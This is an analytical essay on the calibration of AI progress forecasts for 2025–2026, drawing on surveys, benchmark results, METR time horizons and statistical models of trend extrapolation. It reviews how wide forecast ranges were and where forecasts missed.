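The overall FrontierMath forecast was very close to the eventual result, but few respondents may have expected a score near it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the median forecast was roughly 11%, about 30 points too low. Since o3 scored about 24%, AI had passed this forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began. After the announcement, the median was roughly 51%, about 10 points too high.

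According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters submitted their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it. If the FrontierMath answers were split in the same way, and nearly all of the early ones were below 40%, the overall median fell at about the 25th percentile of the later answers. The combined figure was therefore accurate partly by luck, because it mixed forecasts by people who had not seen the jump with forecasts by people who had overreacted to it.

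Forecasters on Metaculus also overreacted. When 15 people had answered the same question there, their combined forecast had a median of 65.7% and quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. The result of 40.7% falls at about the 10th percentile of a bell curve with those quartiles. One reason is that 24% was OpenAI's own figure for o3, while the question was about scores in Epoch AI's tests, where o3's highest score was 18.7%.

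### Most of the ranges were wide enough

We can't tell from median forecasts whether respondents' ranges were wide enough. The organisers also let respondents give 80% intervals, but fewer than two in five of those who answered a benchmark question gave a valid interval.

| Question | Valid 80% intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87% |
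| OSWorld | 127 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 77% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 58% |

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. This is the best direct evidence that forecasters' ranges for benchmark scores can be about the right width.

The Cybench figure is more encouraging than it looks, because 70% of the intervals included a result 20 points above the median forecast. Many of these respondents had therefore allowed for much faster progress than the typical best guess. The FrontierMath figure is less encouraging. The median forecast was almost exactly right, so the forecasters' shared error was close to zero, and more than 80% of their 80% intervals should have contained the result. Only 77% did, probably because many people who answered before o3 had ruled out a score as high as 40%.

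However, the 684 intervals test the forecasters against only five results. If everyone had given the same interval for a benchmark, its result would have fallen inside all of those intervals or none of them. Intervals with only a 65% chance of containing each result would still contain at least four of five independent results 43% of the time. These five results were also related, which makes the test even weaker.

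Revenue grew much faster than respondents typically expected. Their median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, whereas it grew about 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. Just over half of the intervals included the result. Benchmark scores in 2025 had no comparable surprise after the survey closed, so the good coverage on those questions is weak evidence of how much probability respondents gave to an extreme result. An 80% interval also leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, where large jumps would fall.

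### An unusually bullish group

The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. Most (73%) reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047 for a similar milestone.

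The survey therefore shows how well a group that expected rapid progress could forecast, and a broader group might have made lower forecasts. But respondents who were more optimistic about the long run weren't more accurate. Those who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

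AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, with questions that run to the end of the year. It closed on 25 January, and they don't appear to have published interim results. It will be a harder test than the first survey because scores on several benchmarks rose much more in 2026. FrontierMath gained 3.1 in log-odds by September, about four times its gain between o3's announcement and the end of 2025.

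### Forecasts for 2025 that were too high

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. She entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Several AI Futures Project staff also did well overall. Where the group describes a staff member's worst question, the error was expecting too much progress on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified.

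The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. They gave each prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The multiplier averaged about 0.65 across categories of prediction, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months at that pace.

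Individual measures varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the record score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual record rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. For time horizons, the multiplier was either 1.04 or 0.66, because an error made the curve that the group originally published differ from its own model.

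The multiplier also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 0.75, although Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this the worse measure. In July 2026 they revised their main figure to about 0.75 as more data arrived. By October, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

A multiplier below 1 doesn't show that the group's full forecasts were badly calibrated. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely timeline, which was earlier than their median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, events will come after the most likely date more than half the time, even if the forecast is well calibrated. The grading does show that some prominent forecasters expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, so a general tendency to underestimate AI cannot explain the whole record.

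### A jump that came after forecasters had stopped expecting it

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw good arguments for very fast progress that year. One sign of this would have been a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that this had not happened. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but without any very large jump.

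He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would bring them to two weeks of human work around the start of 2028.

The next two models were each well above what Greenblatt had expected, and at least one more followed, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He says the first surprises gave him little reason to change his mind, since some models are bound to be fairly large jumps, but he gave more weight to a further surprise immediately afterwards. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, slightly above its level before the quiet months of 2025.

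Greenblatt also underestimated how well AI would do on software tasks where it could easily check its own work. He had expected it to manage such tasks at about four times the length of those it could manage in METR's tests. By 2026 he estimated the ratio at about 20 and thought it could be well over 100. A forecaster who predicted METR's results perfectly but assumed a ratio of four could still have been wrong by a factor of five about these tasks.

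The AI Futures Project had a similar experience. A few weeks after the group graded its scenario as too fast, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had progressed faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Both cases show how hard it is to learn about rare jumps from a short record. A year without a large jump is a reason to think jumps are somewhat less common, but if they come every few years, most years will not have one, and forecasters still need to allow for one in the next year.

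### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours. Continuing the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a little under 20 hours, and she set her median higher because progress seemed to have sped up.

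In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 5 March that her forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Her median forecast required 2.3 doublings over the year, and this one release accounted for 1.3 of them. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

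Her published percentiles allow a rough estimate of how unlikely this seemed in January. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a bell curve fits them best on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the upper half of her forecast had a standard deviation of about 0.88 doublings. A result of 100 hours is 2.06 doublings, or about 2.4 standard deviations, above her median, so the chance of a result at least that high was about 1%.

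Cotra could have given that result a 10% chance by moving her 80th percentile from 40 hours to about 60, or by keeping the same spread and moving her median from 24 hours to about 46. The higher median would have had some support at the time. Greenblatt later estimated that time horizons had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and another year at that pace would have led to about 52 hours, above Cotra's 80th percentile. Her range covered the long-run trend and a modest acceleration, but not another year of the fastest recent growth.

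The measurements are too uncertain to establish which correction was needed. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, while Cotra's range from the 20th to the 80th percentile covered 1.4. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people. Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. Of 19 estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

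If the spread in her forecast described only AI's true ability, she should have added measurement error to it. METR's interval, treated as a bell curve on the same logarithmic scale, has a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. Combining that with her 0.88 gives about 1.28, which raises the chance of a reported figure above 100 hours from 1% to about 5%. The record is also the highest of several noisy measurements and will tend to exceed the best system's true ability, so a forecaster should also raise the centre of the forecast slightly.

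Some of her other January forecasts look better. She expected the record on Epoch AI's capability index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, so progress on this broad measure was close to her forecast or slightly ahead. She thought an index of 169 would correspond to about 80% or 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but the record there reached 94%. As with earlier releases, the forecast was much further off on a single benchmark than on the average.

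Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, five of which she thought about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five about 20% likely. If she was well calibrated, AI should do about four of the likely tasks and one of the unlikely ones by then. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that AI had probably already done three of the likely tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the unlikely tasks, producing publishable mathematical research, but was still far from another, organising a wedding for 100 guests. She thought AI was completing the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but these counts were still compatible with her probabilities.

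### Three hits out of five

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he reported that three of five results had fallen within his forecast intervals and that his other two forecasts were much too low. These were probably 50% intervals, because Murphy and colleagues usually ask the panel for quartiles. A calibrated forecaster would then expect two or three of the five results to fall inside. If they were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would have only an 8% chance of missing two or more.

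His count is therefore no evidence that his ranges were too narrow. The size of the misses is more informative. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but by his account the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The forecast was 1.3 too low in log-odds, although the small number of problems makes large swings likely. On FrontierMath he forecast 97% for 2030, and the record had reached 94% by September 2026.

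His nearer forecast for FrontierMath is harder to judge because its date is unclear. Todd gives it as 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the experts' median for 2025 was 31%. If his 32% was for the end of 2025, it was only 9 points too low.

Two of his three hits were also provisional, because his forecasts of time horizons and company revenue ran to the end of 2026. The third was for the share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the result of 5.7% was within his interval. For the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success, he expected 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for its groups.

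Reviews made before the deadline are biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. A record score can only rise, so a forecast has definitely missed once someone reports a score above its range, but a forecast that is too high can't be ruled out until the deadline. Cotra's review in March and Todd's in October could therefore identify forecasts that were too low, but not yet any that were too high. Later results can't undo the misses they found, but the balance between high and low errors will be clear only after the year ends.

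Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress was likely to follow one of the two trends, he should have thought a result halfway between them fairly unlikely. A distribution with a peak at each trend would have expressed his doubt better and given the faster trend substantial probability without requiring him to be confident in it.

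## Errors of trend extrapolation

Todd's halfway forecasts and Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 both started from trend lines. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a rule that extended the current trend was about as accurate as the individual participants. Extending a line is an easy way to get a best guess, but it is much harder to estimate how far the result may fall from the line.

### What the interval around a trend line leaves out

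To extrapolate a benchmark score, a forecaster usually puts past records on a scale such as log-odds, where they rise in a fairly straight line, and fits a line to them. The simplest forecast range is based on the residuals, the distances between the past records and the line. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the forecaster's 90% interval reaches about 0.5 on each side of the extended line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) points out that several earlier studies found such ranges too narrow.

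One source of error in trend extrapolation is the slope, which is itself an estimate. An error in the slope produces a forecast error that grows the further ahead the forecast goes. A band drawn from residuals has a constant width, so it does not account for this growth.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Suppose an AI system's time horizon has been doubling every four months. One forecaster expects this to continue, and another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. They predict 3 and 3.4 doublings after one year, which are hard to tell apart in noisy data. They predict 6 and 8.7 doublings after two years, so the second forecaster's predicted time horizon is 6.5 times as long. The second curve reaches infinity after 40 months.

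The process that produces record scores can also change. A new training method might raise scores once without changing the pace of later progress, or it might make scores rise faster from then on. The residuals of a line fitted before the change reflect neither effect.

### A range that includes uncertainty about the slope

Farmer and Lafond wanted ranges for the future cost of technologies, but their mathematics applies to anything that changes at a roughly steady rate on some scale. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

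next year's value = this year's value + μ + noise.

The value is the logarithm of a cost, but it could just as well be the log-odds of a benchmark score. The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise is normal with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so a year of unusually fast progress shifts every later value, whereas in an ordinary regression the series is expected to return to its trend line.

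A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift by their average. To forecast t years ahead, she adds t times that average to the latest value. Her error then has two parts:

- The t future shocks add up to an error with variance tK².
- The average of m changes has variance K²/m. She multiplies that average by t, so the error in the slope contributes t²K²/m.

The future shocks are independent of the past ones, so the variances add:

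error variance = K²(t + t²/m).

The two parts of the error are equal when t = m. If a forecaster looks further ahead than her data go back, most of her error comes from the slope.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. Dividing a normal error by an estimated standard deviation produces a Student t distribution, here with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavy because a forecaster who has seen only a few changes may have seen unusually calm ones, and this is true even if the scores never jump.

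With five past changes and a forecast three years ahead, the error variance is K²(3 + 9/5) = 4.8K², and the standard deviation is 2.19K. Using a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the 95% range is 2.78 times this in each direction, or ±6.1K. If the slope and K were known exactly, the range would be ±1.96 × √3 × K, or ±3.4K. Uncertainty about the slope widens this to ±4.3K, and uncertainty about K widens it further to ±6.1K.

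If a forecaster ignored both and applied the known-slope formula to her estimated K, her 90% intervals would contain only about 74% of results.

| Past yearly changes | 95% range one year ahead | 95% range three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±15.6K | ±34.8K |
| 3 | ±5.0K | ±10.5K |
| 5 | ±3.0K | ±6.1K |
| 10 | ±2.4K | ±4.5K |
| Unlimited | ±2.0K | ±3.4K |

Many AI benchmarks are less than three years old when people forecast their scores, and a history that short gives almost no information about how wide the forecast interval should be. A forecaster can do better by using an estimate of K from older benchmarks, if she assumes that the new one will behave like them.

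### How the formula did on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. For each technology and each possible past date, they fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

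The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. The ranges should therefore have been about 1.4 times as wide, with ±8.6K instead of ±6.1K.

Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that good years tend to follow good years. They added a parameter for the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next. With a value of 0.63, the model matched the size of the forecast errors over the whole 20 years, and the scaled errors fitted the Student t distribution. However, they chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. Estimates from the individual cost records gave only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in slope. Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear breaks in trend, which they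 did not model separately.

They found little evidence of heavy tails beyond those of the Student t distribution. When they simulated random walks with heavy-tailed noise, the noise increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were also larger than expected at long ones. This is only modestly reassuring for AI benchmark forecasts, because many of the cost figures were yearly averages, which smooth out sudden changes. Most benchmark forecasts also look a year ahead or less, where heavy-tailed noise matters most.

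Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell steadily as they increased the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16, as expected if each technology keeps the same underlying slope. But even a long history leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. From 33 years of solar module prices, which had been falling by about 10% a year, they calculated a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

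A different kind of curve would not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The errors of the two forecasts had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so agreement between two extrapolations is weak evidence that either is right.

### What occasional jumps add

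The random walk can include jumps explicitly. Suppose that jumps arrive at random, λ a year on average, with an average size of a and a standard deviation of s. The variance of a yearly change is then

V = K² + λ(a² + s²),

and the variance of the forecast error is V(t + t²/m), the same formula with V in place of K². Jumps therefore don't change how errors grow with time. They change the shape of the distribution, and they make it easy to underestimate V from a short record.

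Suppose a benchmark gains 0.8 in log-odds in an ordinary year, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a jump of exactly 2 occurs once every four years on average. Some of these jumps could be apparent ones created by all-or-nothing scoring, which count here because the forecast is of the official score. In any one year the chance of no jump is 78%, of one jump 19%, and of more than one 3%. The table compares a forecast that includes jumps with one based only on ordinary years. Both treat the slope and the noise as known.

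| | Ordinary years only | With jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Median gain in a year | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 90% interval | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 3.3 |
| Chance of a gain above 2.3 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5 |

If the benchmark starts at 25%, the interval runs from 28% to 59% without jumps and from 29% to 90% with them. The median rises only slightly. A forecaster who responded to past jumps by widening her range equally on both sides would put too much probability on low scores.

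A forecaster may not know that she needs the upper tail. A five-year record has a 29% chance of containing no jump, in which case she will estimate the yearly standard deviation at about 0.4 instead of its true value of about 1.1. If the record contains one jump, it raises her estimated slope by 2/5, or 0.4 a year, and so raises her three-year forecast by 1.2, even if progress has already returned to its old pace.

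That last case shows why it matters whether scores have jumped or their slope has changed. A jump of 2 leaves every later score 2 above the old trend line. If the slope instead rises from 0.8 to 1.8 a year, scores are 1 above the line after one year, 2 after two and 5 after five. After a jump, the forecaster should start from the new level, keep the old slope, and leave an upper tail for the next jump. After a change of slope, she should raise the centre of her forecast by more for each year ahead, and a heavy tail around the old line would be a poor substitute. Two years after the event, the score is 2 above the old line in both cases, so she cannot tell from the latest score alone which happened.

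### Time horizons: many small misses on one side

Early back-tests on language models suggested that averages over many tasks were fairly predictable. In 2024 David Owen, then at Epoch AI, fitted curves of performance against the computing power used in training and extrapolated them to models trained with ten times as much. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Because the curves related scores to computing power, using them to forecast next year's record would also have required a prediction of how much computing power developers would use. The language models Owen studied also came before developers trained systems to reason at length.

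METR's time horizons provide a longer series of measurements over time. METR tests each model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to how long each task takes a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has doubled about every four months since 2024.

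The first signs of faster growth were small. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their time horizons one to three months before a seven-month doubling trend predicted. These gaps are 0.1 to 0.4 of a doubling, which almost any reasonable forecast range would have included. But all four models were early, which suggests that the trend line had become too shallow, so forecasters needed to steepen it much more than they needed to raise the probability of large jumps.

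This steadiness is surprising by the standards of other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, and the standard deviation of their yearly changes (K) was roughly three-quarters of their yearly rate of improvement. By that rule, the 2.3 doublings that Cotra expected in 2026 would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 doublings, twice the spread that her forecast implied. Applying the rule here means extrapolating beyond the sample, because 2.3 doublings a year is nearly twice the pace of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in it. The small forecast errors of 2025 suggest that the rule overstates the noise in time horizons, at least in years when the trend's slope doesn't change.

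The new slope is also uncertain. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* records METR's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 as 123 days, with an interval from 100 to 149. This gives 3.0 doublings over one year, with a range of 2.4 to 3.7. Over two years, the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, even without allowing for noise or another change of slope. METR's previous estimate for the same period was 165 days, which is outside the new interval. New models and revisions to the method had changed the estimate by more than would seem likely from the new interval.

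Models have also approached the limit of what the tests can measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) adopted a larger task set and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new results fell within the earlier intervals. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the slope of the trend is more reliable than the absolute time horizons. METR treats the human completion time for each task as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people who did the tasks would shift every time horizon by a factor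 of 2.3, up or down. Such an error would not harm a forecast if the forecast and the result came from the same tests, but it would matter a great deal if METR changed the tests in between, because a factor of 2.3 equals nearly five months of progress at the recent pace.

### Epoch AI's search for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed, using four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation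 and repeated the process. They scored the curves on later data so that a flexible curve could not win just by fitting past data closely.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The curve that did best across them was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. By this account, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 brought both a jump and a steeper slope. A forecast with a heavy upper tail would have allowed for the jump, but by late 2025 the steeper slope would have mattered more.

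On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. Forecasters have less reason to use the steeper slope for benchmarks without these features.

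Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the acceleration. On any single measure, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines. Such curves can give similar forecasts for six months ahead but vastly different ones for two years ahead, as with the two forecasters of the four-month doubling.

A single company's models can also change the frontier's slope. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration on Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models, which then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the two accelerations did not combine to make the frontier advance at four times its original pace. If the cause was large-scale training in reasoning, which reached Anthropic later, a forecaster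 should expect the new slope to continue but has no reason to expect it to double again.

### The timeline revisions of November 2026

The competing explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the slope should keep rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

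Five days later the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

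METR's range affects how we should judge the earlier forecast. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, AI's contribution would have been even smaller and the result much less surprising. A forecast of such a figure needs a range that includes measurement error, as do forecasts of time horizons.

The new dates are also extrapolations, and they differ by more than a year depending on the method and data series. When the group kept only the runs of its existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gave late 2027. Extrapolating the growth in staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. These differences do not include the error within each method.

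Other curves fit the Anthropic data too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart with a jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but this combination fits quite well. Over the next year, a doubled slope predicts two years' worth of progress at the old rate, dprkay's fit predicts 1.63 years' worth, and a jump alone would predict one. If the acceleration compounds, the forecast is far higher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year.

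### The break in pretraining loss

Later that month, after the AI Futures Project's revision, OpenAI published the pretraining loss (average error in predicting text) of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that none of them had trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to these results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to a breakpoint in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio is between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

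A break this large may be a delayed jump rather than a change of slope. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and solved the problem in early 2026. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's argument. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that the decline then sped up less clearly than OpenAI's, which also fits.

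The explanations lead to very different forecasts. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.08 between 2022 and February 2026, and nine months at the new rate would reduce it by another 0.12. Together, the two declines average about 0.045 a year over the whole period.

| Explanation of the break | Expected fall in loss over the next year |
|---|---|
| One jump, then the 2022–2025 pace | 0.02 |
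| Catching up after a stall, then the average pace since 2022 | 0.045 |
| Lasting change of slope | 0.16 |

There are too few models after the breakpoint to rule out any of these. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

None of the explanations justifies multiplying the slope of a benchmark forecast by seven. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, skills that many benchmarks test. According to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic large gains on Epoch AI's capability index with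 almost no change in loss.

The benchmark indices also show no break matching the one in loss. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index, which METR used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), departed from its earlier trend in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores could rise while loss stayed the same, as happened before 2026. If the two can diverge, a break in one is a reason to give some probability to faster progress in the other, but a poor basis for a new central forecast.

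### Benchmark trends and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that these trends are a poor guide to performance on useful work. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the task lengths that their models manage on real internal work with 80% success. Naam compared these with estimates for the same models on METR's scale, which he derived from their scores on Epoch AI's capability index. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario differed from the companies' estimates by factors of 111 and 114. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with internal estimates of about 12 minutes from OpenAI and about 9 minutes from Google.

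Naam's critics reply that the capability index may not be the right measure. He had to convert its scores into time horizons, so any error in the conversion changes his ratios. They also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could help explain the gap for the best model, but it cannot explain ratios of 33 and 41 for the same models.

Another reply is that some internal tasks are impossible, which could account for much more. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's logistic curve, equal steps in the log-odds of success correspond to equal factors in task length, and in log-odds the step from 80% to 94% is as large as the step from 50% to 80%. For a model whose 50% time horizon is five times its 80% time horizon, the impossible tasks would therefore cut the measured 80%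 time horizon to a fifth. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model could not reach 80% at any task length. Comparing 50% time horizons would test Naam's argument better, because if 15% of the tasks were impossible, those horizons would fall by only about a third.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

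A constant gap would not affect forecasts of METR's own measurements, and someone forecasting work inside companies could correct for it by dividing by a fixed factor. Naam claims that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem. He reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, a correct forecast of benchmark scores will overstate progress on internal work by more each year. But the comparison covers only four months so far, and the recent benchmark trend predicts just one doubling in that time.

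## Experiments on why forecast ranges come out too narrow

A range based only on the scatter around a trend line leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty about the line itself. People also leave out uncertainty when they have no trend line. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked students and professionals for ranges around many kinds of quantities, and the ranges have usually contained the answer less often than they should. This habit may also affect forecasts of AI benchmark scores, but it can explain only part of their record, because it should make ranges too narrow on both sides and most of the known misses were on the high side.

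### Ranges that should have been almost certain

In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1969) asked Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis to estimate quantities such as US egg production in 1965. For each quantity, the students gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values. The researchers described the extreme values differently to different groups.

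| Extreme values requested | Answers | Share of true values outside them | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | 700 | 47% | none |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | 700 | 38% | very few |

The students gave roughly the same ranges whatever the researchers asked for. In two later groups, before any training, 33% of true values fell within the students' 50% ranges and 61% fell within their 98% ranges. If the errors followed a bell curve, the 50% ranges were 63% as wide as they should have been, and the 98% ranges were only 37% as wide. Widening every range enough to correct the 50% ranges would still have left about 17% of true values outside the 98% ranges.

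For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a beta distribution to the quartiles and used its extremes in place of the ones the students had stated. This did not reduce the number of misses. Murphy and colleagues complete their expert panel's forecasts in much the same way, by fitting curves to the panelists' quartiles. If those quartiles are too close together, as the students' were, the fitted curves will have tails that are too thin.

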